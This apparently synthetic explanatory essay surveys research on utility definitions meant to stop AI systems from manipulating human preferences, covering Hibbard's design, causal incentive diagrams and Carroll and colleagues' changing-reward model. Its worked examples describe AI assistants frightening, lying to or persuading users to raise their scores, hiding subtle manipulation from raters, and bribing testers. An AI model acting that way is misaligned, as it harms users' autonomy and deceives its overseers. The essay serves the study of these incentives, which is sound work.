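# Utility Definitions That Remove an AI's Incentive to Manipulate Human Preferences

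## How an AI can gain by changing what people want

In AI safety research, preference manipulation means that an AI system changes what people want because the change earns the system a better score. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so designers score systems by people's reactions, such as clicks, ratings and stated satisfaction. A system can then raise its score by serving people well, but also by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

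Some remedies still use people's values to judge outcomes, but fix which version of those people the values come from. The *reference point* is the moment or hypothetical situation from which the values are taken. Proposals use people's values as they are when the AI starts running (with or without later updates), as they would be in a world where the AI never acted, or as a past person would hold them after having time to reflect.

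### Agents and what they maximise

Most of this literature reasons about an idealised agent. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) describes this agent as sending an *action* to its environment at each time step and getting an *observation* back. The environment is everything outside the agent, including people. The *history*, h, is the full list of actions and observations so far. The agent cannot be sure what will follow an action, so it uses an *environment model*, which gives the probability ρ(o | ha) of seeing observation o after history h and action a.

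A *utility function* gives each possible course of events a number, and the agent tries to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Hibbard gives the example of a robot that sees a hitman about to shoot someone. If the robot shoots at the hitman, it may kill him, wound him or miss. With Hibbard's utilities and probabilities, shooting has an expected utility of 0.764 and not shooting has 0.36, so the robot shoots.

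Designers often build the utility out of a *reward function*, which scores each single step, and take the sum of the scores. Hibbard's agent works in roughly this way. It gives the history a score u(h) between 0 and 1 at every step, and shrinks later scores by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Two equations then define the value v of any situation:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over actions a of v(ha)

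v(ha) = sum over observations o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The upper equation defines the value of a history as its present score plus the discounted value of the best next action. The lower equation defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories that may follow it, weighted by probability. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation branches out over possible futures, much as a chess program looks ahead. Calculating these values and taking the action with the highest one is called *planning*.

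The equations treat human minds like any other part of the environment. If flattering people on Monday raises the scores from Tuesday onward, an agent that maximises those scores will choose flattery just as it would any other useful action.

### Early warnings

Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent that no real computer could run exactly. In a 2005 book, he discussed the possibility that such an agent would manipulate or threaten the humans who give it reward. His later survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), still lists this possibility among the social questions about AIXI. In 2011, Daniel Dewey argued more generally that a reward-maximising agent may rearrange its surroundings so that it receives reward whether or not anyone's goals are met. He preferred agents that start out unsure of their utility function and treat what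 they observe as evidence about it.

In 2001, Hibbard suggested that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and use those signs to reinforce its behaviour. He later conceded that such an agent might alter people so that they show more happiness. A drawing in his book shows a machine that first earns its reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps.

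In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard met the problem again in a more careful design, where simulated people rate possible futures. He saw that the agent would be "motivated to modify the utility functions" of the people it served. His fix was to rate futures by the values people held when the agent was created. According to *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give a person almost any set of values. An AI told only to satisfy human preferences would then be expected to change those preferences.

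### Ten days with an assistant

Suppose an assistant serves one user for ten days. If it serves her present taste, it earns 5 a day, or 50 in all. If it instead spends the first day persuading her to change her taste, it earns 0 that day, but she then rates a cheap product at 9 a day for nine days, or 81 in all. With her original taste, she would have rated the same product at 2 a day, or 18 in all.

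| Plan | Each day scored by that day's taste | Every day scored by the starting taste |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the present taste | 50 | 50 |
| Persuade on day one, then supply the cheap product | 81 | 18 |

The middle column shows *live evaluation*, which scores each moment by the values the person holds at that moment, even if the AI has changed them. By this measure, persuasion scores 81 and plain service scores 50. When the person's starting taste is used instead, plain service still scores 50, but persuasion scores 18.

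Persuasion can give the assistant a higher total even over a short horizon or with a low chance of success. Over two days it yields 9, compared with 10 for ordinary service, but over three days it yields 18, compared with 15. Suppose instead that persuasion works only with probability p, and that after a failure the assistant returns to ordinary service for the remaining nine days, for a total of 45. The expected total is then 45 + 36p, which exceeds the 50 from ordinary service throughout when p is greater than 5/36, or about 14 percent.

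Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call live evaluation "real-time reward". They consider simple cases in which a person can move from one set of values to another but never back. They prove that if the average score available after the move is higher than the best available without it, live evaluation favours the move for any sufficiently long horizon. In the ten-day example, the averages are 9 and 5. They also argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time already use live evaluation in effect, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

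The 81 may not be a mistake, since the changed user really is satisfied. Carroll and colleagues show that the arithmetic does little to settle the question. In one of their examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants conspiracy content. They retell the story with the same mathematical structure but with a personal trainer whose nudges turn a tired client into an energetic one, and the influence starts to look welcome. Choosing the right-hand column is therefore a moral decision, and it risks *lock-in*, which means keeping a person's values as they were, against changes she would otherwise have made.

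### Direct and indirect incentives

Live evaluation gives the assistant a *direct incentive* to persuade the user, because changing the user's values changes the standard the assistant is scored by. Scoring every day by the user's initial values removes that gain.

Scoring outcomes by a user's original preferences does not remove every gain from changing what she wants, because people with changed values also act differently, and their actions may score well by their original preferences. This is an *indirect incentive*. Suppose a user's original preferences rate a day with a language lesson at 8, but she keeps skipping the lesson. The assistant spends the first day frightening her about her job, which scores 0, and she attends for the next nine days. That plan scores 72 by her original preferences, while ordinary service scores 50. The assistant therefore gains by manipulating her unless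 the fright itself lowers the score by at least 22 points. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes the general point that leaving preferences out of the reward function is not enough, because incentives to control them return wherever preferences and the rest of the world affect each other.

Researchers look for such gains with causal influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its utility. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) states that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. On the graph, this requires a path of arrows from the decision, through the event, to the utility.

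*Agent Incentives* (2021) applies the test to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what she clicks, so her opinions lie on a path from the posts to the system's utility. If the designers instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of her original opinions, the path through her later opinions disappears. The system still has reason to pick posts that she would originally have liked.

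The test is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. A missing path rules an incentive out, but a path that is present shows only that there may be one, as Everitt and colleagues point out, because the effect along an arrow can be zero. It is also easy to miss an arrow. *Discovering Agents* (2022) re-examines the predicted-clicks scheme on the assumption that the model of the user comes from past click data, as is common in practice. A change in how people react to recommendations then also changes how the predictions depend on the model, so influencing the user can affect the score. The original proposal was probably meant for predictions derived some other way, but a designer who derives them from click data may not remove the incentive to influence the user.

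### Removing an incentive is less than preventing manipulation

An agent's behaviour may change people's values even when the agent gains nothing from the change. We call this *influence as a side effect*.

Farquhar and colleagues showed in a simulation that a recommender can change users' preferences even without an incentive to do so. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and it assumed that users grow more interested in whatever they see. When recommenders were trained by a method that removes the incentive to control preferences, users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, at about the same accuracy, but they still drifted. Some drift occurred even when the system recommended articles at random. Because the effect of exposure was assumed, the simulation is weak evidence of how large the drift would be among real users.

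Whether the leftover influence matters depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable but manipulable thing to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be like that, because people are already exposed to influences pulling in many directions, but they know of no way to prove it.

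Side effects can also be systematic. Suppose the articles that most interest someone, given her present outlook, are also the ones that would radicalise her. A system that picks articles only for how much they interest her will then radicalise her about as reliably as one built to radicalise her. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the general point that an incentive to control one variable may lead an agent to the same decisions as an incentive to control another, even when the agent has no incentive to control the second.

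For this reason, Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an *inaction policy*, under which the AI does nothing. An AI influences a person's values if it changes the probabilities of how those values develop, compared with inaction. An objective creates an "incentive for influence" if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition deliberately includes side effects, which the causal-diagram tradition leaves out. It is more cautious, but it requires someone to specify what "doing nothing" would mean for a system that people already use every day.

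An agent may also have an incentive and never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes incentives that are *present*, meaning that the behaviour would improve performance, from those a learner *pursues*. For example, a recommender scored on its predictions has an incentive to drive away users it finds hard to predict. It may not pursue that incentive if its learning algorithm is short-sighted, or if it lacks the capacity or training to exploit it. So a test that shows no such behaviour is weak evidence that the design is sound, because a more capable learner could behave differently under the same score.

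### Values and beliefs

The assistant in the ten-day example changed its user's taste, but it could have got the same 81 by lying. If it told her on day one that the cheap product prevents heart disease, she might rate the product at 9 without any change in her values. A safeguard that protects only her values wouldn't stop this lie, because the lie changes only her beliefs. A safeguard that freezes her ratings as they stood at the start would stop it, but would also ignore the effect of true information. If the assistant truthfully tells her that her usual brand contains lead, her new, lower rating of that brand is the one that should count.

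A person's values are hard to separate from her beliefs and moods because a rating reflects all of them at once. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues replace the word "preferences" with *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and passing moods. Methods that infer what people want from what they do tend to pick up all of these influences, and might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Similarly, someone who has just eaten breakfast will turn down another. Few people would call that a change of values, but the data contain only a lower rating for breakfast.

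Carroll and colleagues think that a change in a person's beliefs or appetite should generally not count as a change in her reward function. But they expect it to be very difficult to separate such changes fully from changes in the reward function, and cite results that learning people's biases is impossible in general. Even if designers could separate a person's values from her beliefs, they would have to choose which beliefs to combine with those values, since no one can evaluate something without some beliefs about it. They could use correct beliefs instead of her own, but would then have to decide which beliefs are correct. Some changes may not divide into changes of belief and changes of value at all. A person who visits a slaughterhouse may come away with new beliefs, new values or both, and be unable to say which.

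## Judging the future by people's values at the start: Hibbard's 2012 design

To judge the future by people's original values, a designer must first get those values into the machine, and people are bad at writing them down. Hibbard describes experiments in which men looked at photos of two women's faces and picked the one they preferred. The experimenters sometimes handed a man the photo he had rejected, and many explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard concludes that a machine should learn values from large amounts of human behaviour. He compares this to translation software, which works better when it learns from real texts than when it follows linguists' rules.

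Learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only once it has the right values. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard addresses this problem with two agents. The first observes people and learns a model of the environment, but never acts. The second then takes over and acts, using a utility function derived from that model.

### The observing agent

The observing agent does a single calculation. It searches through computer programs that might describe the world, including the people in it, and reports the program q with the highest score:

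score of q = P(h_m | q) · φ(q)

Here h_m is the history recorded before the acting agent starts. P(h_m | q) is the probability that program q would produce the recorded observations, and φ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. Suppose a program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2 at every step. If the recorded observations are 1, 0, 1, then P(h_m | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The program with the highest score, q_m, becomes the environment model.

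An accurate model has to cover how people respond to an AI, so the record needs to include an AI's actions. The observing agent can't supply these, so Hibbard uses many weaker AIs, which he calls surrogates, each talking with just one person. He argues that because the surrogates don't communicate with each other, none can learn a model of society and become dangerous.

Hibbard proves that the observing agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The score depends only on the candidate program and the record, which is complete before the agent reports anything, so a false report can't raise the score. The agent also makes no predictions, so it never works out what people will do with its report. Hibbard admits the result may seem obvious, but thinks unintended behaviour is subtle enough to make the proof worthwhile.

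The proof shows that the report is honest, but the model may still be wrong. The model is the program that scores best on a limited record, so it may predict people badly in situations the record doesn't contain. The proof also doesn't cover the surrogates, whose safety Hibbard assumes. Even without a model of society, a surrogate could change the tastes of the one person it talks to. If it changes them, the acting agent will treat the changed tastes as the person's original ones.

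### Asking people in the future

The acting agent plans with the equations given earlier, so it needs a utility for every possible future. Its environment model contains simulated people, or *model humans*, and Hibbard's idea is to ask them. His notation keeps track of who answers and what they are rating. (The 2012 paper writes h_0 and z_0 where the later book has h_m and z_m.)

| Symbol | Meaning |
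|---|---|
| h_m | the recorded history at the start, when the acting agent takes over |
| q_m | the environment model learned from h_m |
| h' | a possible later history of actions and observations that continues h_m |
| z' | one way the model's internal states could unfold to produce h', including what happens to the people |
| z_m | one way the model's internal states could have unfolded up to the start |
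| d | one person on the list D of people who count |
| h_d(z') | what person d goes through in z' |
| u_d(z') | the values d holds at the end of z', as a utility function |
| u_d(z_m) | the values d holds at the start, as a utility function |

In Hibbard's first definition, each person's contribution is u_d(z')(h_d(z')), which is person d's rating of what she has gone through in z', judged by the values she holds at the end of z'. To get this rating, the agent runs the model forward to that point and asks the model human in ordinary language, which yields a number w between 0 and 1. For young children, the agent asks the models of their parents or guardians instead.

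The program is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. The agent takes a weighted average:

u_d(z')(h_d(z')) = Σ P(z'' | z') · w(z'') / Σ P(z'' | z')

Each z'' is a continuation of z' in which the model human hears the question and answers within a time limit, and both sums run over all such continuations. Suppose she answers 0.6 with probability 0.5, answers 0.8 with probability 0.3, and otherwise fails to answer in time. Her rating is then (0.30 + 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.675.

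Because the model human is asked to rate futures, the designers only need a model that behaves like the person and don't have to find where in the program the person's values are stored. The model can also rate huge numbers of specific futures, most of which the real person would never think to mention in a written list of values.

The actual history h' may fit several internal histories z', so the agent weights each one by its probability:

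u(h') = Σ P(z' | h', q_m) · (average rating of z')

The ratings apply to the state of the modelled world because an agent scored only on its observations could feed itself pleasant ones. Hibbard developed this remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), supporting it with examples but no general proof. In one example from Hibbard's book, an agent earns utility by guessing a hidden variable. It can guess correctly 99 percent of the time if it watches the world, but only half the time if it overrides its own sensors, so it keeps watching.

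That safeguard doesn't stop the agent from changing people. In the example of the user with the ten-day assistant, dividing her daily scores by ten puts them on Hibbard's scale. If the agent serves her present taste, the model human in that future gives a rating of 0.5. If the agent persuades her to like the cheap product, the model human in that future is the persuaded user, and the rating is 0.9. The agent therefore prefers persuasion. The formula u_d(z')(h_d(z')) is live evaluation because the same future z' determines both the life and the person who rates it, so the agent can raise the rating by changing either one.

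### Asking people at the start

Hibbard's fix replaces u_d(z')(h_d(z')) with u_d(z_m)(h_d(z')). Each person's life in z' is still rated, but by the values she held at the start.

People sometimes judge their own futures by their present values. A drawing in Hibbard's book shows a man holding a syringe and imagining himself as an addict. He knows addiction would make him neglect his health, family, friends and work. He cares about those things now, so he rejects the drug, even though his future self would want it.

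The repaired rating is harder to compute, because the person at the start hasn't lived through the future she has to rate. The agent has to show it to her:

1. It runs one copy of the model to the end of z'.
2. It runs another copy to z_m, where the model human still has her starting values.
3. It builds a simulation, with pictures and sound, of a short interval at the end of z', and presents it to the model human at z_m.
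4. She explores that world by choosing what to look at, and the agent uses her choices to select what to show her next.
5. She gives the future a number between 0 and 1.

The formula for her rating has the same form as before, but the continuations now start from z_m and include her exploration:

u_d(z_m)(h_d(z')) = Σ P(z'' | z_m) · w(z'') / Σ P(z'' | z_m)

The record h_m doesn't determine every fact about the start. For example, it may be consistent with the user having been either tired or rested that morning. The agent therefore calculates the rating each possible starting version of her would give and weights these ratings by P(z_m | h_m, q_m). The result is u_d(h_m)(h_d(z')), her rating given everything the record shows about her.

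Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, gives a compact version of the idea, a utility function with three arguments. Call it U(h_m, h_x, h'). The agent learns its model from h_m, people at the end of h_x supply the values, and h' is the history they judge. Both definitions then fit the same form:

| Who rates the future | Form | Serve her present taste | Persuade her |
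|---|---|---|---|
| The person living in it | U(h_m, h', h') | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The person at the start | U(h_m, h_m, h') | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Replacing h' with h_m in the middle position removes the direct incentive to manipulate. While planning, the agent compares many possible histories h', and its actions affect which of them will happen. If the values came from h', its actions would also affect the values used to rate the outcome. But h_m is already over and no action can change it, so every plan is rated by the same values. Persuading the user still changes the future she rates, but not the values she rates it by.

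### Combining people's ratings

The agent serves many people, so it has to combine their ratings. Hibbard's formula for the rating of z' is:

(1 / |D|) · Σ f(u_d(h_m)(h_d(z')))

The sum runs over everyone on the list D, |D| is the number of people on it, and f is a function that gives extra weight to the worst off.

Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's subjective ratings. But if an AI can't combine them, it can serve only one person, and a powerful AI would make that person a dictator. He compares the 0-to-1 scale to "one person, one vote" because it limits how much anyone can contribute. Someone who gives every future a 1 has no effect on the AI's choices, since only differences between futures matter. Averaging over many people also smooths out some of the inconsistency in individual answers.

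The function f comes from Hibbard's reading of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least well-off. The agent could apply this principle by using the lowest rating anyone gives instead of the average. Hibbard rejects that option because the agent would then help only the least contented person, and if nothing could satisfy that person, the agent could not improve its score.

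He chooses a compromise in which f always rises but becomes less steep as ratings increase. Its first derivative is positive and its second is negative, which makes it *concave*. He doesn't specify a function, but f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 would qualify. Raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 then adds 0.135 to the sum, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, calls this part of the design "a hack", but sees no good theoretical answer to the problem of human utility values.

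The concave function also gives minorities some protection, depending on its shape, but it doesn't remove hostile values. If most people at the start want to subjugate a small group, they will give higher ratings to futures in which that happens, and the group's low ratings may not outweigh theirs. Hibbard discussed this problem with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard suggested that designers might need to filter such wishes out of the values before using them, which he called "semantic surgery", but the formula doesn't include this step.

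### Why the list of people is fixed too

Fixing people's values would do little good if the agent could choose whose values to count. Suppose ten people are alive at the start, and nine rate some future 0.8 while one rates it 0.1. The average is 0.73 if we leave f aside. If the agent could add ten new people who rate everything at 1, the average would rise to 0.865 even though the original ten people's lives had not improved. Hibbard therefore limits D to the people alive at the start, whom the designers list explicitly.

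Removing people would be just as dangerous. If the dead dropped out of the average, the agent could raise it from 0.73 to 0.80 by killing the person who gives a rating of 0.1. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list and counts their rating as 0, so killing that person would lower the average to 0.72.

As Hibbard writes it, the rule assigns a zero for anyone who is dead at the moment that supplies the values. If that moment is the start, everyone on the list is alive, so the rule has no effect. A future in which a person dies gets whatever rating she gives it at the start. Most people would presumably rate such a future low, though a mother might rate one highly if she died saving her child. The rule matters if the designers later switch to values from a more recent moment, which Hibbard thinks they should do periodically.

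An explicit list also settles one of Muehlhauser's questions, which is who counts as human. He asks about infants, people with severe brain injuries and, in the future, minds copied onto computers. Hibbard's designers have to decide such cases when they write the list. Anyone they leave out, including everyone born later, counts only if people on the list care about them. The mathematics would work equally well with a list of only the AI's owners, and this possibility worries Hibbard more than technical failures do.

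### Viewing a life and living it

Hibbard acknowledges that the model human views the future without experiencing it. Someone who has never had children might watch an evening with three of them, notice mostly the noise, and rate it too low. She could also give a high rating to a life of constant pain if her future self hides the pain well.

Hibbard replies that an immersive simulation, perhaps with senses beyond sight and hearing, can show a lot about someone's health, freedom and happiness. He thinks it reasonable to expect people as a group to give low ratings to catastrophes they can see. He also knows of no other way to get the values out of the model, since nobody knows how to read them directly from the program.

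Judging a future from outside is sometimes an advantage. Muehlhauser describes a future in which AIs alter people's brains to make them happy and leave them lying on the ground, attached to drips. Those people might rate their lives at 1, but most people at the start, seeing them from outside, would presumably give a rating close to 0. An AI with the repaired design would therefore avoid this future, while an AI using the first definition would aim for it.

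The reply is weaker for subtle changes, which preference manipulation will often involve. A visitor can see that people are on drips, but she may not see that an AI spent years steering them toward their opinions.

The length of the simulation makes this worse. In Hibbard's notation, the person rates h_d(z'), her whole history in that future, but the procedure shows her only a short interval at its end. This matters less because the agent calculates a utility at every time step and adds them up, with a discount factor close to 1 so that the distant future counts almost fully. A bad day therefore gets a low rating at its own time step. But because each rating covers only a short interval, the starting person never judges how one interval led to another.

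In the example of the assistant that frightens its user into attending language lessons, the user, judging by her values at the start, views the tenth day, sees herself in a classroom learning the language, and gives the day a high rating. If she knew she was there because the assistant had frightened her, she might rate it much lower. A longer simulation, or an account of how the future came about, would help, but someone would have to decide what to include.

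Hibbard's strongest claim for the design is that no unintended action by the agent will cause human extinction. He argues that every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum, so the agent's utility function will too. Muehlhauser objects that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some people think extinction would be better than the present state of the world if it involved little suffering. Hibbard answers that people who prefer death are mostly under duress, which a capable AI could relieve, and that natural selection doesn't produce creatures that generally want not to exist.

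Even if Hibbard is right about people's ratings, his conclusion doesn't follow, because the agent maximises expected utility. Suppose a safe plan leads to a future that everyone rates at 0.60. A risky plan has a 99 percent chance of a future rated at 0.70 and a 1 percent chance of extinction, rated at 0. The risky plan's expected rating is 0.693, so the agent chooses it. The result is the same with the concave function given above. Ratings can't go below 0, which limits the penalty for extinction, so the agent may accept a small chance of it in return for a modest improvement.

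### Futures that mislead the judge

The acting agent consults a model of each person, which will contain errors. Ordinary errors become more serious when the agent searches many futures for the highest score, because it tends to pick futures that the model overrates. Suppose that a million futures are equally good, and that each rating contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-rated future will typically look about 0.24 better than it is.

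Averaging over many people would almost eliminate errors of that kind, but not errors that the model humans share. They are likely to share many, since they all belong to one program learned from one record. If the program overestimates how much people enjoy being entertained, it may do so for everyone.

A model of human values that is fixed at the start keeps any mistakes it has then. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that uses the same estimate of the true utility function at every step. Such an agent has no incentive to tamper with the evidence about what people value, but it also learns nothing more from it. Hibbard's proposal to relearn the model periodically would address this problem.

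A more awkward problem is that the model human rates a future after exploring it, and what she sees may change her values. A future could contain a brilliant film that converts almost anyone who watches it to the AI's way of running things. If she comes across the film during her visit, she may give that future a 1. The agent would again have a direct incentive to manipulate her, by bringing about a future with such a film in it, even though it can't change what she valued at the start.

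Hibbard discusses a similar risk in his chapter on testing. He imagines an AI that runs in a simulated world while human testers wait to view the results. The AI might place a written or spoken message in its simulated future offering the testers a bribe. Hibbard's safeguard is to finish the simulation before anyone looks at it, so a bribed tester can no longer help the AI. That safeguard wouldn't work for the acting agent, because the viewer's answer is the agent's score.

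A designer also could not require that the visit leave the model human's mind unchanged, because she visits the future to learn about it. The designer would need to separate what she learns from what persuades her, which raises the earlier problem of separating beliefs from values.

### When people at the start don't object to being changed

The repaired definition removes the reward for making people easier to please, but it doesn't protect their values for their own sake. Suppose the agent can reduce traffic deaths either by redesigning roads or by making people afraid to travel. If people at the start view both futures and rate each 0.7, the agent is indifferent. A small saving in time or materials could then lead it to make people afraid. It will avoid changing people only if the change lowers the ratings, which requires the people at the start to notice the change and object to it.

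An agent that loses points only when people notice manipulation has a reason to hide it. Hibbard comes close to saying this when he calls the design manipulative and adds that if people give low ratings to overt manipulation by AI, "the manipulation would be subtle". He accepts this because he thinks any AI above the human level will probably be intrusive and manipulative, and that this behavior should be based on human values.

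Hibbard returned to the question in 2019, when he compared his work with *Human Compatible*, a book published that year by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should begin uncertain about those preferences, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard finds these principles very close to his own. His 2012 paper had won a prize for the best safety paper at its conference but had since been largely forgotten, and he describes the agreement as a form of vindication.

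Hibbard's design follows Russell's advice less closely on uncertainty. Russell advises designers to assign some probability, however small, to every logically possible set of preferences, and Hibbard says that his agent does so through Bayesian reasoning. But the observing agent reports only the most probable program. That program can still give several answers with different probabilities, but the design loses any possibility that appears only in the rejected programs.

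Russell suggests that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer, while Hibbard prefers interactive simulations, which let viewers look at things a film might leave out. Hibbard also acknowledges a weakness in his paper: it didn't refer to existing research on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do.

Russell warns against using AI to engineer human preferences, and Hibbard agrees "wholeheartedly". But his design contains no rule against it, so whether the agent does this depends on how people at the start rate futures in which their values have changed. Hibbard calls this "an interesting question" and leaves it open. If people rate any such future low, the agent will avoid manipulating them, but it will also resist changes they might have made through education or experience. If they care only about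 health, comfort and safety, the agent can change their values whenever that helps provide them.

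## What goes wrong when the starting preferences never change

Hibbard's repaired design uses people's starting preferences to evaluate every later moment, even if people change, so the AI gains nothing by making them easier to please. But people's values also change for ordinary reasons, and a fixed standard can then serve them badly. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to study such cases.

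### A model in which values can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues' version, the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP), adds the person's mind. It has five parts:

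- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the AI's possible actions
- T(s', θ' | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves from s to s' and the person from θ to θ' when the AI takes action a
- R_θ(s, a, s'), a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ

Because T covers both the world and the mind, an action can change either. Each reward function can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a man could rate days with and without cigarettes both when he smoked and after he quit.

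Informally, the reward function for a cognitive state is what a designer would get by running the best available learning method on the person in that state. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows all of these reward functions and how the AI's actions move the person between states. No real designer knows this, but they argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulties they find remain even for a designer with full knowledge.

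That designer still has to decide which cognitive state scores each step. For an interaction of H steps (the *horizon*), three simple choices are:

real-time reward: U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

final reward: U_FR = Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

initial reward: U_IR = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Each sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1, and the formulas differ only in the subscript on θ. Real-time reward scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. Final reward scores the whole interaction by the person's preferences at the end, on the theory that people judge best in hindsight. Initial reward uses the person's preferences at the first step, the same reference point Hibbard uses.

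Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, it is always possible to treat the person's mind as part of the world and use one reward function for everything. This does not let the designer avoid the choice, because the proof does not show which rule to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy content, which puts him in an "influenced" state, or does nothing, which returns him to his "natural" state. Bob scores the content at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state.

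The score for doing nothing matters too. In the personal-trainer story, which has the same mathematical structure, the person scores it at 10 before the influence and −100 after it. With those values, live evaluation gives these totals if Bob starts in his natural state:

| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Influence throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

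The first step of influence scores −100 because Bob hasn't changed yet when he evaluates it. The second step brings the total back to zero, and with a horizon of three or more steps, influence has the higher total. Under final reward, influence scores higher even with a single step, because the Bob who exists after that step gives it +100 and natural Bob's −100 isn't counted.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and influence scores −300, so the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, influence scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300, so the AI keeps feeding him conspiracy content. If a chance event returned him to his natural state, the AI would influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again, even though he would now hate the content.

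So the same formula can protect Bob or trap him, depending on his condition when the AI starts running. Carroll and colleagues give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the first session and then optimises for them. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that session, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

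A defender of live evaluation could say that the numbers in Bob's story are wrong. If natural Bob dreaded life as a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step far below −100, and even lower when the horizon is long. Carroll and colleagues reply that natural Bob would then be setting his score to outvote influenced Bob. Influenced Bob could raise his own score in response, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever.

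The defender also has to assume that scores from different selves are on the same scale. Another of their examples shows how much depends on this. A person scores a step without influence at 5 and a step with influence at 0. After being influenced, she scores everything 20 points higher, so the same steps get 25 and 20. Over two steps, the totals are:

| Who scores | No influence | Influence on the first step only |
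|---|---|---|
| Her original self | 10 | 5 |
| Her changed self | 50 | 45 |
| Whichever self exists at each step | 10 | 25 |

Both selves prefer no influence, but live evaluation favors influence because the changed self gives higher scores. Someone who thinks a higher score means a happier person might accept this. Carroll and colleagues think an AI should respect judgements that all of a person's selves share. Initial reward would respect this one, because the initial self does all the scoring.

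### Why a longer horizon favours influence

Bob's case resembles Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1, which concerns one-way changes of values. Live evaluation favours such a change if the change raises the average score available per step and the horizon is long enough. The theorem covers settings with finitely many states and actions, no randomness and only two cognitive states.

The proof works because the loss from causing the change is fixed, while the gain grows with every later step. In the ten-day example, persuasion loses 5 on the first day and gains 4 on each later day. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the AI stops, but similar arithmetic determines the outcome in his case.

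Giving AI systems short horizons, as the theorem might suggest, removes some kinds of influence but encourages others. Clickbait gets a better reaction today but makes users distrust the site tomorrow, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon can make it worthwhile to build addictive habits, which take time to form. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

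### The poet who hates poetry

Under initial reward, the AI can also push a person away from the preference it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt their example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would then hate living as a poet.

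Under initial reward, the assistant encourages Derek to become a poet and then to remain one. This plan scores well because it is judged by his original ambition. Derek now scores each step at −10, but the initial-reward formula has no term for that. Under live evaluation, the assistant would leave him alone. The optimal plan under final reward is even stranger, because the assistant encourages him at every step except the last. Derek then wants to be a poet again, and since the plan is scored by his preferences at that point, he approves of all his earlier poetry.

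The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart as such. It is after the poetry, and the change of heart comes with it.

Carroll and colleagues' appendix contains a second example with more detailed numbers, although they admit it is less plausible. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until his target rises to three, and he then drinks two.

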